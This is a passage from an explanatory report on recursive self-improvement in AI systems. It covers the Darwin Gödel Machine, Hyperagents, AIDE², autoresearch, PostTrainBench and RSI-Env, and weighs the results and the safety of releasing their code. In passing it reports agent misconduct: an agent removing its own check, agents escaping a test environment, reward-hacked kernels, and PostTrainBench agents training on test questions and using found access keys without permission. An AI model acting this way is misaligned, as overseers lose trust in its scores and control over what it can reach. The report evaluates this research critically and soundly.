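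These gains are less dramatic than they look. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the early progress was just learning that format. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions to each task by hand, it reached 59% and 0.348, which was not statistically significantly different from Hyperagents. The new system therefore roughly replaced a human engineer's adjustments, which is useful, but it did not clearly improve on them.

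The transfer results are more impressive. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave their rewriters, now frozen, 50 rounds to build a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved rewriters produced graders that agreed with human experts 63% of the time, while the original rewriter's typical result was still zero. Transferring only the evolved rewriter gained almost as much, 62 points, but transferring only the part that solves tasks gained 10.

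So the self-rewriting agents had learned something general about improving programs. They had created records of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong. One agent detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of submissions and corrected this, raising the reviewer's accuracy from 49% to 63%.

This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving, but not that it can keep improving for longer. When the researchers let the rewriter keep changing for 200 rounds, earlier experience gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but their final score of 64% was not significantly different from the 61% reached by those starting from scratch. When the grader was already good, the system gained only four points on the full benchmark, from 56.1% to 60.1%.

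Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and scoring stay the same. This capability ceiling applies to these tasks and the models the researchers used, mainly Claude 4.5 Sonnet for rewriting. Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that open-ended self-improvement still has limits wherever researchers can measure it, partly because it needs outside checks and computing power.

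Letting the system control more of the search did not remove the ceiling either. In a preliminary test, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, and they quickly rediscovered well-known search formulas. They scored 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

### What the teams published, and with what precautions

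Both teams published their code and experiment logs, and the Hyperagents team also released its best agents. Mintlify, a documentation site, reports that the Hyperagents licence forbids commercial use.

In both projects, people monitored the agents and ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with time limits and little or no internet access. The Darwin Gödel Machine team did not use the evolved agents in real software development. It planned to release the code with sandboxing on by default and without any component that grants elevated access to a computer. The Hyperagents team kept the scoring program, the tasks and the model outside the code that agents could edit. These precautions were sensible for the experiments, but someone who downloads the code can remove most of them.

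Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were confident their work had never been unsafe but that "scaled up versions of it could be". They thought the benefits of the research outweighed the risks. The Hyperagents paper warns that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards like sandboxing "may become increasingly strained or infeasible". *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that when a system changes its improvement procedure, people need to reassess the checks on later updates. Hyperagents can change their improvement procedure in any round, so a safety review of the published version does not cover the versions it produces.

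Publication has had benefits too. Anyone can read the logs to see how many changes failed and when the gains began to shrink, evidence of a kind that Recursive and Anthropic kept private. Roesner and Kohno (2026) used the published code in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* to show that a poisoned benchmark can lead evolved agents to write insecure software. Others have built on the ideas to improve the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants.

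### Does a fixed model make publication safe?

Both systems keep the underlying model frozen, so the loop can only change how an agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues call the Darwin Gödel Machine "inherently limited" by what the model can do. This limit suggests a reasonable defence of publishing the code. People who download it get a better way to use a model they already had, and the gains stop once the agent makes full use of that model. If another company hosts the model, that company can also revoke their access. The plateau in Hyperagents is consistent with this defence, though the fixed tasks could explain it equally well.

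However, the model is fixed only during a run, and the next user can choose a different one. According to Mintlify, the Hyperagents code works with GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and many other models. Roesner and Kohno replaced the models in the Darwin Gödel Machine with the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5-397B. These could handle the self-rewriting, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b produced broken code. A developer who tests the loop only with a weak model may therefore badly underestimate it. A user who runs an open-weight model on their own chips also has no provider to cut them off.

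It is harder to say how much the loop would add to a much stronger model. Zhang and colleagues put newer models into agents that had already evolved, and the results differed sharply between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the starting agent and 59.5% in the evolved one, an even larger gain than the older model's. On Polyglot, its score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8% after 80 rounds of evolution.

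The Polyglot result suggests that a strong model depends less on its harness. With OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, the loop raised the agent's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Just replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the starting agent gave a score above 30.7%. If this is typical, releasing a strong model matters much more than releasing a loop like this one.

But these tests put a stronger model into a finished harness. They didn't measure what happens when the stronger model also does the rewriting, where it might propose better changes and break fewer agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that AIDE², a similar loop in which the newer Claude Opus 4.7 proposes the rewrites, found seven successive improvements in eight days. A plateau with last year's models is therefore weak evidence that this year's models would plateau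 too.

A capable agent might also retrain the frozen model. Zhang and colleagues envisioned agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but left this out because it would have been expensive and complicated. Other researchers have already built loops that retrain models. Someone with open weights and enough chips could add this step, and the original model would then no longer limit what the agent could do.

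The safety assurances also depend on which model is used. The 2025 paper attributes the system's safety partly to the limitations of the best models at the time. The warning that comes with the Hyperagents code, which Mintlify reproduces, calls overtly malicious actions highly unlikely "under our current settings and with the models we use". That was a fair description of the experiments, but the code will stay available as models improve. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 were much more capable than the model that had removed its markers a year earlier.

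Publishing these two systems still seems reasonable. The basic loop is simple enough that a competent programmer could rebuild it from the papers, and the companies with the strongest models have their own research loops. But the fixed-model defence shows at most that the code was safe with the models the teams tried, and it weakens as stronger models become available for users to plug in.

A developer could make a better case by running the same loop with three increasingly capable models and measuring how the gain changes. The tasks should be hard enough that no model gets close to a perfect score. If the gain shrinks as the models get stronger, the published loop will matter less over time. If it grows, the developer should hesitate before publishing the next one. Testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5 with o3-mini, so the tests for an 80-round run would cost at most about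 $400, not counting the rewriting. Stronger models and harder tasks would cost more, but probably still very little compared with training a model.

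## AIDE²: a research agent that rewrote its own code for eight days

AIDE² practises on AI research, rather than on coding tasks as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Weco AI, a startup that sells research agents, announced the system in July 2026. In eight days it turned a simple research agent into one that did better on several kinds of task not used in the run. Weco then tested whether the improved agent was also better at improving agents, which few groups have tried. The result was inconclusive.

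### One agent edits another

The inner agent does ordinary automated research. It receives a task with a numerical score, such as predicting house prices from a dataset, and writes a program to do it. It runs the program, reads the score and any error messages, then improves one of its earlier programs or drafts a new one. It repeats this until it has used up a fixed budget.

The outer agent does research on the inner agent. At each step it proposes a rewrite of the inner agent's code, and the rewritten agent then works through a suite of AI research tasks. The system combines the hidden scores of its solutions into a single grade, *g*, and keeps the rewrite only if this grade beats the best so far. If $a_k$ is the rewrite from step *k* and $a^*_k$ is the best agent after that step, the rule is:

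$$a^*_k = \begin{cases} a_k & \text{if } g(a_k) > g(a^*_{k-1}) \\ a^*_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

According to *AIDE²* (2026), the software company Noqta's summary of the announcement, the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that allowed more attempts for the same money. The budgets were set in dollars, so a rewrite could not gain an advantage by spending more.

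*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends identifying any part of the outer process that stays fixed in a self-improving system. In the eight-day run, the outer agent stayed fixed. It edited each accepted rewrite in the next step, but no rewrite ever took over the editing. Weco calls the loop recursive self-improvement, but the run was only partly recursive in the stricter sense, where the improved version carries out the next round.

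### Public and private scores

While it works, the inner agent sees only a public score for each program. The outer loop grades the agent on a private score, which comes from test material the agent can't see.

Suppose an agent tries 200 small variations of a program and submits the one with the best public score. If all the variations are equally good, the winner is the one that happened to suit the public examples, and its private score will be no better than average. A rewrite that made the agent better at finding lucky variations would raise the agent's public score but not its grade. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public score, so a loop that relied on that score could have accepted them.

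The private grade also becomes less reliable with repeated use. The inner agent never sees it, but the loop used it to compare 99 rewrites and kept the winners, some of which may have won by luck. Because the grade is not strictly a held-out test, Weco also ran the agents on other benchmarks.

### Seven accepted rewrites

The loop accepted seven of the 99 rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which its staff had refined for two years. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

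Weco tested the starting agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85 (AIDE47 and AIDE85), and its production agent on four held-out benchmarks. The table gives average scores, plus or minus one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | AIDE47 | AIDE85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
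| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

AIDE85 beat the starting agent on all four, by margins that are unlikely to be due to luck. The weather result is the best evidence of transfer, because improving a program that simulates the atmosphere is very different from the tasks in the loop, but it rests on only three runs per agent. The starting agent's large standard error shows that its three runs varied widely, while AIDE85's were nearly identical, so part of the improvement was in reliability.

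AIDE85 clearly beat the production agent only on the algorithm contests, where the production agent did no better than the starting agent. AIDE85's lead on MLE-Bench was about one standard error, and the two were practically level on FML-Bench. Noqta therefore overstates the result in claiming that eight days of self-improvement "beat two years of expert hand-tuning". The production agent also has to work with existing product features, while Weco admits that the discovered agents are complex and hard to interpret, and may contain code that does nothing. Still, it is impressive that an automated search matched a strong commercial agent so quickly.

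The gains also carried over to other models. With a budget of $20 per task, AIDE85 on Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, while the starting agent on the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796. A better harness can therefore sometimes make up for a weaker model, which weakens the case for relying only on restricted access to the model. But the starting agent was a poor harness for Fable, and on MLE-Bench the improved one raised Fable's score by less than one standard error.

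### What AIDE85 does differently

The starting agent always improves its highest-scoring program, so nearly all of its solutions descend from one draft. AIDE85 keeps several approaches going by writing drafts under five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It usually chooses among them with a standard rule, UCB1, which favours strategies with good results but gives a bonus to those the agent has tried less often. In 30% of steps it chooses partly at random instead. Every five steps it takes the best program so far and continues it under a different strategy, so a stalled search can change direction without starting again.

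AIDE85 also manages its memory better. The starting agent puts the code and output of every earlier attempt into each prompt, so its prompts keep growing. AIDE85 includes a short summary instead, and adds up to three recurring error messages only if at least 15% of its programs have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. Under a dollar budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

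This kind of gain is largely a one-off. In 48 of its larger-budget ALE-Bench runs, the starting agent stopped early because its prompts had grown too long for the model. Once a rewrite has cut the prompts fifty-fold, the next one can't do so again. A loop that starts from an inefficient agent will therefore make large early gains, which are little evidence of how much it would improve a well-designed agent.

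Some of the other changes were less useful. A rule meant to avoid lucky high scores never changed which program the agent submitted. The loop also rejected many textbook ideas. Majority voting, for example, required extra model calls, and the money for them could have paid for more search.

One change in AIDE85 affected how a task was scored. The script that computed the task's hidden score failed on every test case if any one case failed, and AIDE85 includes a patch that prevents this. Weco notes that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its own check, but the patch can also raise an agent's grade on that task even if its solutions are no better. If an agent's code can repair the scoring, it may also be able to make it more lenient. Weco should have moved the scoring to where the agent's code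 couldn't change it and graded AIDE85 again.

### Less reward hacking, on one measure

Weco also checked whether the agents had become more likely to cheat. The agents wrote kernels for AI chips and saw how much faster each one was when tested alone. The researchers then put the kernels into real training runs. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it tested more than 2% faster alone but kept less than half of that gain in training, or crashed there.

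The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for AIDE47 and 32% for AIDE85. The production agent also scored 39%. Nothing in the loop directly rewarded a lower rate. Most likely, agents got better private grades when their solutions worked beyond the tests they could see, though Weco doesn't know which rewrites were responsible for the drop.

The sample was only 38 cases, so these rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases, and AIDE85 had three fewer than the production agent. The definition also counts honest but fragile kernels. Weco's July figures, as reported by Noqta, were 63% for the starting agent, 34% for AIDE85 and 42% for the production agent. The order is the same, which suggests that the improvement is real but its size depends on how it is measured.

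### Reading a ceiling from the curve

It is unclear whether the loop was approaching a capability ceiling. The waits between the last four acceptances were 8, 16 and 22 steps, and the final 14 steps brought no more, which suggests that improvements were running out. But the same might have seemed true at step 27, when two quick gains had been followed by 21 failures, just before the first of five more successes.

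Lengthening waits are also what we should expect from a loop that improves nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, analyse a loop in which every proposal is exactly as good as the starting agent and the scores differ only by chance. The first proposal has a 1/2 chance of beating the starting score. The second has a 1/3 chance of being the best of three, and so on. For 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

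$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

About two of these would come in the first ten steps and the other two over the remaining 89. The curve would rise quickly and then flatten, although no agent had improved and there was no ceiling to approach.

AIDE² accepted seven, which by the same formula would happen by luck about 11% of the time. It accepted two in the first ten steps, as expected, and five afterwards. The surplus came late, which is mild evidence against a plateau. But if the two other runs were about as long, the average over all three is 4.3 acceptances, almost exactly as many as a useless loop would produce. The number and spacing of acceptances therefore don't show on their own that AIDE² was useful, though the held-out benchmarks do.

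The sizes of the gains don't help much either. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average, while Weco describes differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. Picking the highest of many noisy grades also exaggerates the total gain. In the model of Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the best of 100 equally good agents scores on average 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the excess would be 0.025, a third of the rise AIDE² reported. A rewrite that gets a high grade by luck also becomes the new best agent, so later rewrites build on a change that may not help and have to beat an inflated grade.

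The held-out scores are better for estimating a ceiling because the loop didn't select on them. On ALE-Bench, the first 47 steps added 177 points and the remaining 52 added 77, or 44% as much. If each further stretch of about 50 steps added 44% as much as the one before, the score would approach 1,849, only 59 points above AIDE85's.

That estimate is very sensitive to error in AIDE47's score, which has a standard error of 26 points. If the true score were 26 points higher, the ratio would be 0.25 and the ceiling 1,807, leaving 17 points of improvement. If it were 26 points lower, the ratio would be 0.68 and the ceiling 2,011, leaving 221 points. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmark, since scores on the other three did not measurably improve after step 47. With the $20 budget and a longer time limit, AIDE85 scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench without any further rewriting, which is above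 the central estimate of the ceiling.

More independent runs would help separate a real plateau from bad luck. Another improvement, which needs less computation, is to grade every apparent winner again, with fresh random choices, before accepting it. In a run like this one, this would mean re-grading perhaps ten or twenty agents instead of all 99, and it would catch many agents that won only by luck.

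### The ignition test

Weco's researchers argue that self-improvement can accelerate only if the discovered agents are better at running the outer loop than the agent that discovered them. They call this comparison an ignition test. Noqta reports that "ignition" is the second level on Weco's scale of self-improvement, and that Weco claims to have reached only the first, a sustained improvement that transfers to new tasks.

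For the test, the researchers ran the loop again from AIDE47, with 50 steps in each run. In three runs AIDE47 was also the outer agent, so it was rewriting itself. In three others the production agent did the rewriting. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE47 as the outer agent and 0.782 with the production agent.

AIDE47 reached its final range after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent. If that difference is real, it matters a lot, because an improver that does the same work in half the steps doubles the speed of research. But with only three runs for each agent, the researchers consider both results inconclusive. They say only that AIDE47 was not obviously worse at the job.

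Final grades may also have been the wrong measure. The original run had continued from AIDE47 for about the same time and ended at 0.778. If the tasks and budget keep every agent near 0.78, even a far better improver would finish there, and would differ only in how fast it reached that score. A fair test needs tasks on which scores can still rise substantially.

Working on its own code may also have helped or hurt AIDE47. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends trying both improvers on several starting agents, because a revised improver may work well only with the agent it developed alongside. Weco used a single starting agent.

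Passing the test would show that better agents are better improvers. It would not prove that progress accelerates, because the feedback ratio also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### How often anyone tests the recursion

Weco's test was inconclusive, but most published work doesn't run such a test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for preprints that mention recursive self-improvement and found 90 that describe their own system that way. Of these, 90% evaluated the final system on something beyond the development tasks, though often not on tasks kept fully separate. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the results independently. An AI assistant did much of the classification and made considerably more mistakes than the human coder. In a random sample that people checked, however, the share with repeated runs was even lower, at 14%.

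Twenty-six of the 90 claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better. Only four of those 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. The usual alternative is to track one system's gains over time, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that this cannot show whether the improver got better when each state of the system comes with only one improver. Suppose any improver would gain 0.1 on agent A and 0.8 on agent B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one appears eight times as good, although the two are identical. More data of the same kind would never reveal that they are identical, so a study has to test both improvers on the same agent.

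Another common design compares a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver stays fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *SelfSearch* (2026), a study of self-editing coding agents, found that keeping the improver fixed lowered average success by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. This shows that letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but not that the last improver was better than the first, because the two loops soon worked on different agents.

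The few same-start tests mildly support the idea of recursive improvement. MetaRSI gained 7.2 points with its updated improver and 4.9 with the original. The Self-Taught Optimizer's improved version beat its first version on GPT-4, but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so whether a loop passes the test may depend on the model. The audit excludes Hyperagents because its main transfer experiment moved the task-solving part along with the rewriter. That seems a little strict, since Hyperagents also transferred the rewriter alone and found almost the same gain.

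### What a decisive test would cost

Weco calls a stronger ignition test prohibitively expensive. We can roughly estimate the cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two improvers, when repeated runs of the same improver vary with standard deviation *s*, one needs about this many runs of each:

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

Reliably detecting a difference as large as the normal variation between runs takes 16 runs each, and a difference half that size takes 63. With three runs each, Weco could reliably have detected only a difference well over twice the normal variation. Other small studies have the same problem. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which studied agents that control robots, found no detectable benefit from letting an agent test itself within a session, but by its own calculation could have detected only a difference of about 14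 points or more.

Running each of two improvers 16 times, at 50 steps per run, would take 1,600 steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $275 per round, and at that rate 1,600 steps would cost about $440,000. Testing the 32 final agents on the three held-out benchmarks where Weco set a dollar limit would add at most $28,000. Repeating all of this from three different starting agents would cost about $1.4 million in total. The real cost could easily be several times higher or lower, because the $275 rate comes from a different system.

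That is a lot for a university group or a small startup, but it is about a third of one percent of what Recursive has committed to its cloud contract. It would cover only one comparison between an earlier and a later improver, and showing that the gains compound would require repeating the comparison for several generations. The leading AI companies could afford such a test, and so could a government that wants to know whether gains from self-improvement compound.

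### What Weco sells and what it published

Weco has a commercial interest in showing that research agents can improve themselves. The page for *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, a talk by its chief executive, Jiang, describes a platform on which such agents write and test code for uses such as fraud detection. But Weco also reported an ignition test that its product did not clearly win or lose, and wrote in its announcement that "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system". Its later paper added FML-Bench, the least favorable of the four benchmarks. No outside group appears to have repeated the eight-day run, so the results still depend on Weco's own measurements.

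Weco AI has published an earlier research agent, *AIDE ML*, which is a free version of the original AIDE. Its MIT licence lets people use, change and sell it. It works with hosted models or with one on the user's own computer. Weco describes it as a version for research and directs companies to its paid platform. The release predates AIDE², so it didn't include the outer loop or the agents that the loop discovered.

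However, those who want AIDE85's improvements may not need its code. Weco's paper describes the five strategies, the search rule, the summaries and the thresholds, and a competent programmer could add most of them to the free agent. The outer loop is also simple to describe, and a capable coding model could run it. Rebuilding the system would cost much less than testing whether its improved agents are better at improving agents.

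## Small training experiments: whether their results hold for large models

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a model without changing its weights. Other research loops change how a model is trained, which is closer to what an AI company does when it builds its next model. Outsiders can afford such loops only on small models, while the largest training runs use millions of times more computation. The small loops are therefore evidence about a capability ceiling only to the extent that their results transfer, meaning that changes that improve a small model also improve a large one.

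In most of these experiments, the agent is a frontier model such as Claude or GPT, and only the model it trains is small. The experiments therefore test the agent's research skill fairly directly, but they are much weaker evidence of how its discoveries would work in a large model.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, the three-file loop that a Flint user could run. The agent may edit one training script, which contains the model's design and its optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. It may not change the data or the scoring. The score is validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. Karpathy estimates in the README that comes with the code that the agent can run about 100 experiments a night.

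Karpathy then let an agent work for two days on nanochat, his small kit for training a chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 helpful changes, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), an informal retelling of Karpathy's post, the agent experimented on a 12-layer model and the larger model had 24 layers. The kit widens a model as it adds layers, so a model with twice as many layers has about eight times as many weights.

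The 11% is the reduction in the time that eight H100 chips need to train a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of language tests. The leaderboard in *nanochat* gives 2.02 hours on 4 March. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, and gu-log both report 1.80 hours after the agent's changes, which is 10.9% less. Testing the changes on the larger model was a useful check, because the loop had chosen the 20 changes by their scores on the small one and some had probably scored well by chance. But the 11% covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

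People had made faster progress just before the agent did, cutting training time from 3.04 to 2.02 hours between late January and early March. Switching to a better dataset accounted for 0.74 hours of that, more than three times what the agent's 20 changes saved combined. An agent running autoresearch as supplied could not have made this switch because the rules don't let it change the data, so some limits on an agent's progress come from what people allow it to edit.

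Most of the problems the agent found were oversights and poor settings. For example, it noticed that a missing multiplier made the model's attention too diffuse, and that one part of the network lacked regularisation, a technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Kahn describes critics who said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good settings that large companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The agent can do much more than AutoML, but in this run it mostly found things that a thorough search through the settings might also have found.

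This matters for transfer because a company whose code already has the multiplier gains nothing by adding it. So an improvement can work on a larger model in the same codebase and still be useless in a different codebase.

### Ten thousand runs by Prime Intellect

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for autonomous research, describes a similar experiment with far more computing power. For two weeks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a target loss in as few steps as possible. They could change only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $42,000 at $3 an hour, Opus had reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

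That is only 2% fewer steps, after 14 times as many experiments as Karpathy's agent ran. This suggests diminishing returns, though progress in the contest was harder because many people had already worked on it.

The agents also relied heavily on the human contestants. In one phase, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline. The best recipes built on methods that contestants were posting at the time. Claude found one of the most useful methods only because the researchers had to restart it, and it then looked at the newest submissions. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

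Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, compared 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. The agents started from a training recipe that took 3,290 steps and tried to reduce that number. The best result in the public contest was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closes 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 and closed 8%. Fable's run lasted almost nine days and GPT-5.5's about one, but Fable had already closed 41% after 24 hours. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, so luck is unlikely to explain Fable's 224-step lead.

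In May, GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps. It had far more time then, but much of that result probably came from other people's work and Claude's, which it could access.

Nearly all the models in the August experiment found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed the idea when their own code crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and revisited rejected ideas after the training recipe changed. No model found a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the contest. Tests of open-ended research address that question more directly.

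The loop and the task were the same for all 18 models, so changing only the agent greatly changed the limit on what the loop could achieve. Someone who tested only GPT-5.5 would have concluded that such a loop can recover less than a tenth of what people had achieved.

### PostTrainBench

Autoresearch and the speedrun are about pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do post-training on its own. The agent gets a base model with at most about 4 billion parameters, a target test, one H100 chip and ten hours. It starts without code or training data, but it may search the web and choose any method.

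Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, coding, function calling (using software tools in the right format), creative writing and health advice. Agents may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring or substitute another model. If a second AI system catches an agent cheating, the run receives the untrained model's score.

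The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the official post-trained models improve least over the base models:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on test *i*. The official models gain 27.5 points on competition mathematics and 83.5 on function calling, so a point in mathematics counts about three times as much as a point in function calling.

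In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. The base models reached 18.1% without training when shown a few worked examples. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format, as with Hyperagents' early progress on paper reviews.

By November the scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

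| Who did the post-training | Overall | Function calling | School mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0% | 21.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen's developers | 44.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 49.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official model. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the average gap across all four base models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement in eight months is large. A plateau in the spring scores would have been a poor basis for predicting the autumn scores.

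Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the final score as a measure of broad post-training competence, which is true of the agent because it has to handle 28 different assignments. The score doesn't show whether the resulting models are broadly capable, since each run trains for one test and damage to other abilities isn't penalised. The agents therefore had an easier job than the official developers, who had to make one model that was good at everything. This includes the agent that trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version.

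Rank and colleagues also caught agents training on the test questions, downloading models that others had already post-trained, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A loop that selected on these scores without a good judge would probably have kept some of that behaviour.

### RSI-Env: the new system continues the work

Unlike in PostTrainBench, the small model itself becomes the researcher in *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026). The experiment starts with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, in a very simple harness. The agent may edit its harness, train its model, or both. Once a new version passes a check that it runs, it takes over the next round. Notes, code and failed experiments carry over, and each run lasts at most ten three-hour rounds.

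A separate program controls the scoring and the archive of versions. It accepts any version that works, even a worse one. In most settings, the agent never sees a test score or learns which tests the researchers will use, so it has to invent its own ways to check progress. This setup prevents the simplest forms of reward hacking, but the agent can easily mislead itself.

In the most successful run, the researchers told the agent to improve its use of knowledge. It first scored 82% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Rewriting its harness raised the score to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its own model on them, which raised the score to 88%. So few examples cannot have taught the model many facts. They more likely changed how it looks up facts, checks them or phrases an answer.

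This is recursive in the stricter sense, because the improved version carried out the next step and changed its own weights. AIDE² did neither in its eight-day run. But two steps are far too few to estimate a ceiling. Each added three points, which could be the start of steady growth or the last of the easy gains. Three points on a 500-question test is 15 answers, and there was one run of each kind. The total gain of six points is harder to attribute to chance than either step alone.

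The run doesn't show that the rewritten harness was a better researcher, either, because the original harness never attempted the second step for comparison.

The losses elsewhere were larger than the gain. The final system fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 12.4% to 5.6% on Terminal-Bench, which tests practical work on a computer. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, but that is only four more questions out of 30. The agent had instructions to preserve its other abilities. In another run, the agent had SimpleQA as its stated target and could ask for feedback on its score, yet it ended at 65.6%, more than 16 points below its starting score.

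These losses matter especially for recursion, because the system that gets worse at science questions and computer work also has to do the next round of research. It could raise its target score for a few rounds while slowly losing the skills it needs to continue.

Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the Qwen system, but the results were not reliably better than when the system improved itself. On the knowledge task, the system reached 88% by improving itself and 86.6% with Sol, and stayed at 82% with Astra. On competition mathematics, Sol's changes led to a higher score than self-improvement when Sol knew the target (70% against 60%). Both outside models avoided the collapse to 65.6%.

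The RSI-Env result may mostly reflect how long each model kept working, so it does not show that research skill hardly matters. When the agents worked without a named test, Sol used little more than one of its 30 hours, Astra used between four and seven, and the Qwen system used at least 24. Neither Sol's nor Astra's final system included any change to the weights. The instructions allowed an agent to stop when it saw no further justified improvement. Prime Intellect, by contrast, told its agents never to stop and found large differences between strong and weak models.

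### How companies predict a large run from small ones

AI companies also have to judge large models by small ones, because they can't afford to try hundreds of ideas at full size. They use scaling laws, formulas that describe how the loss falls as a model gets more computation. A simple form is

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

where *C* is the compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to small runs. Suppose *E* is 1.7, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run. Runs at 1, 10 and 100 times that size have losses of 2.70, 2.49 and 2.33. Each tenfold increase removes about 21% of whatever loss remains above 1.7. If the pattern continues, a run a million times larger than the smallest will have a loss of 1.95.

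A change to the training recipe can alter *a*, *b* or both. The table compares three invented changes. Each figure is the compute the old recipe would need to match the new one, divided by the compute the new one uses. A figure of 1.7 means the old recipe would need 70% more compute, and a figure below 1 means the change does harm.

| Change | Smallest run | 100 times larger | A million times larger |
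|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.1) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Growing gain (*a* = 1.03, *b* = 0.11) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
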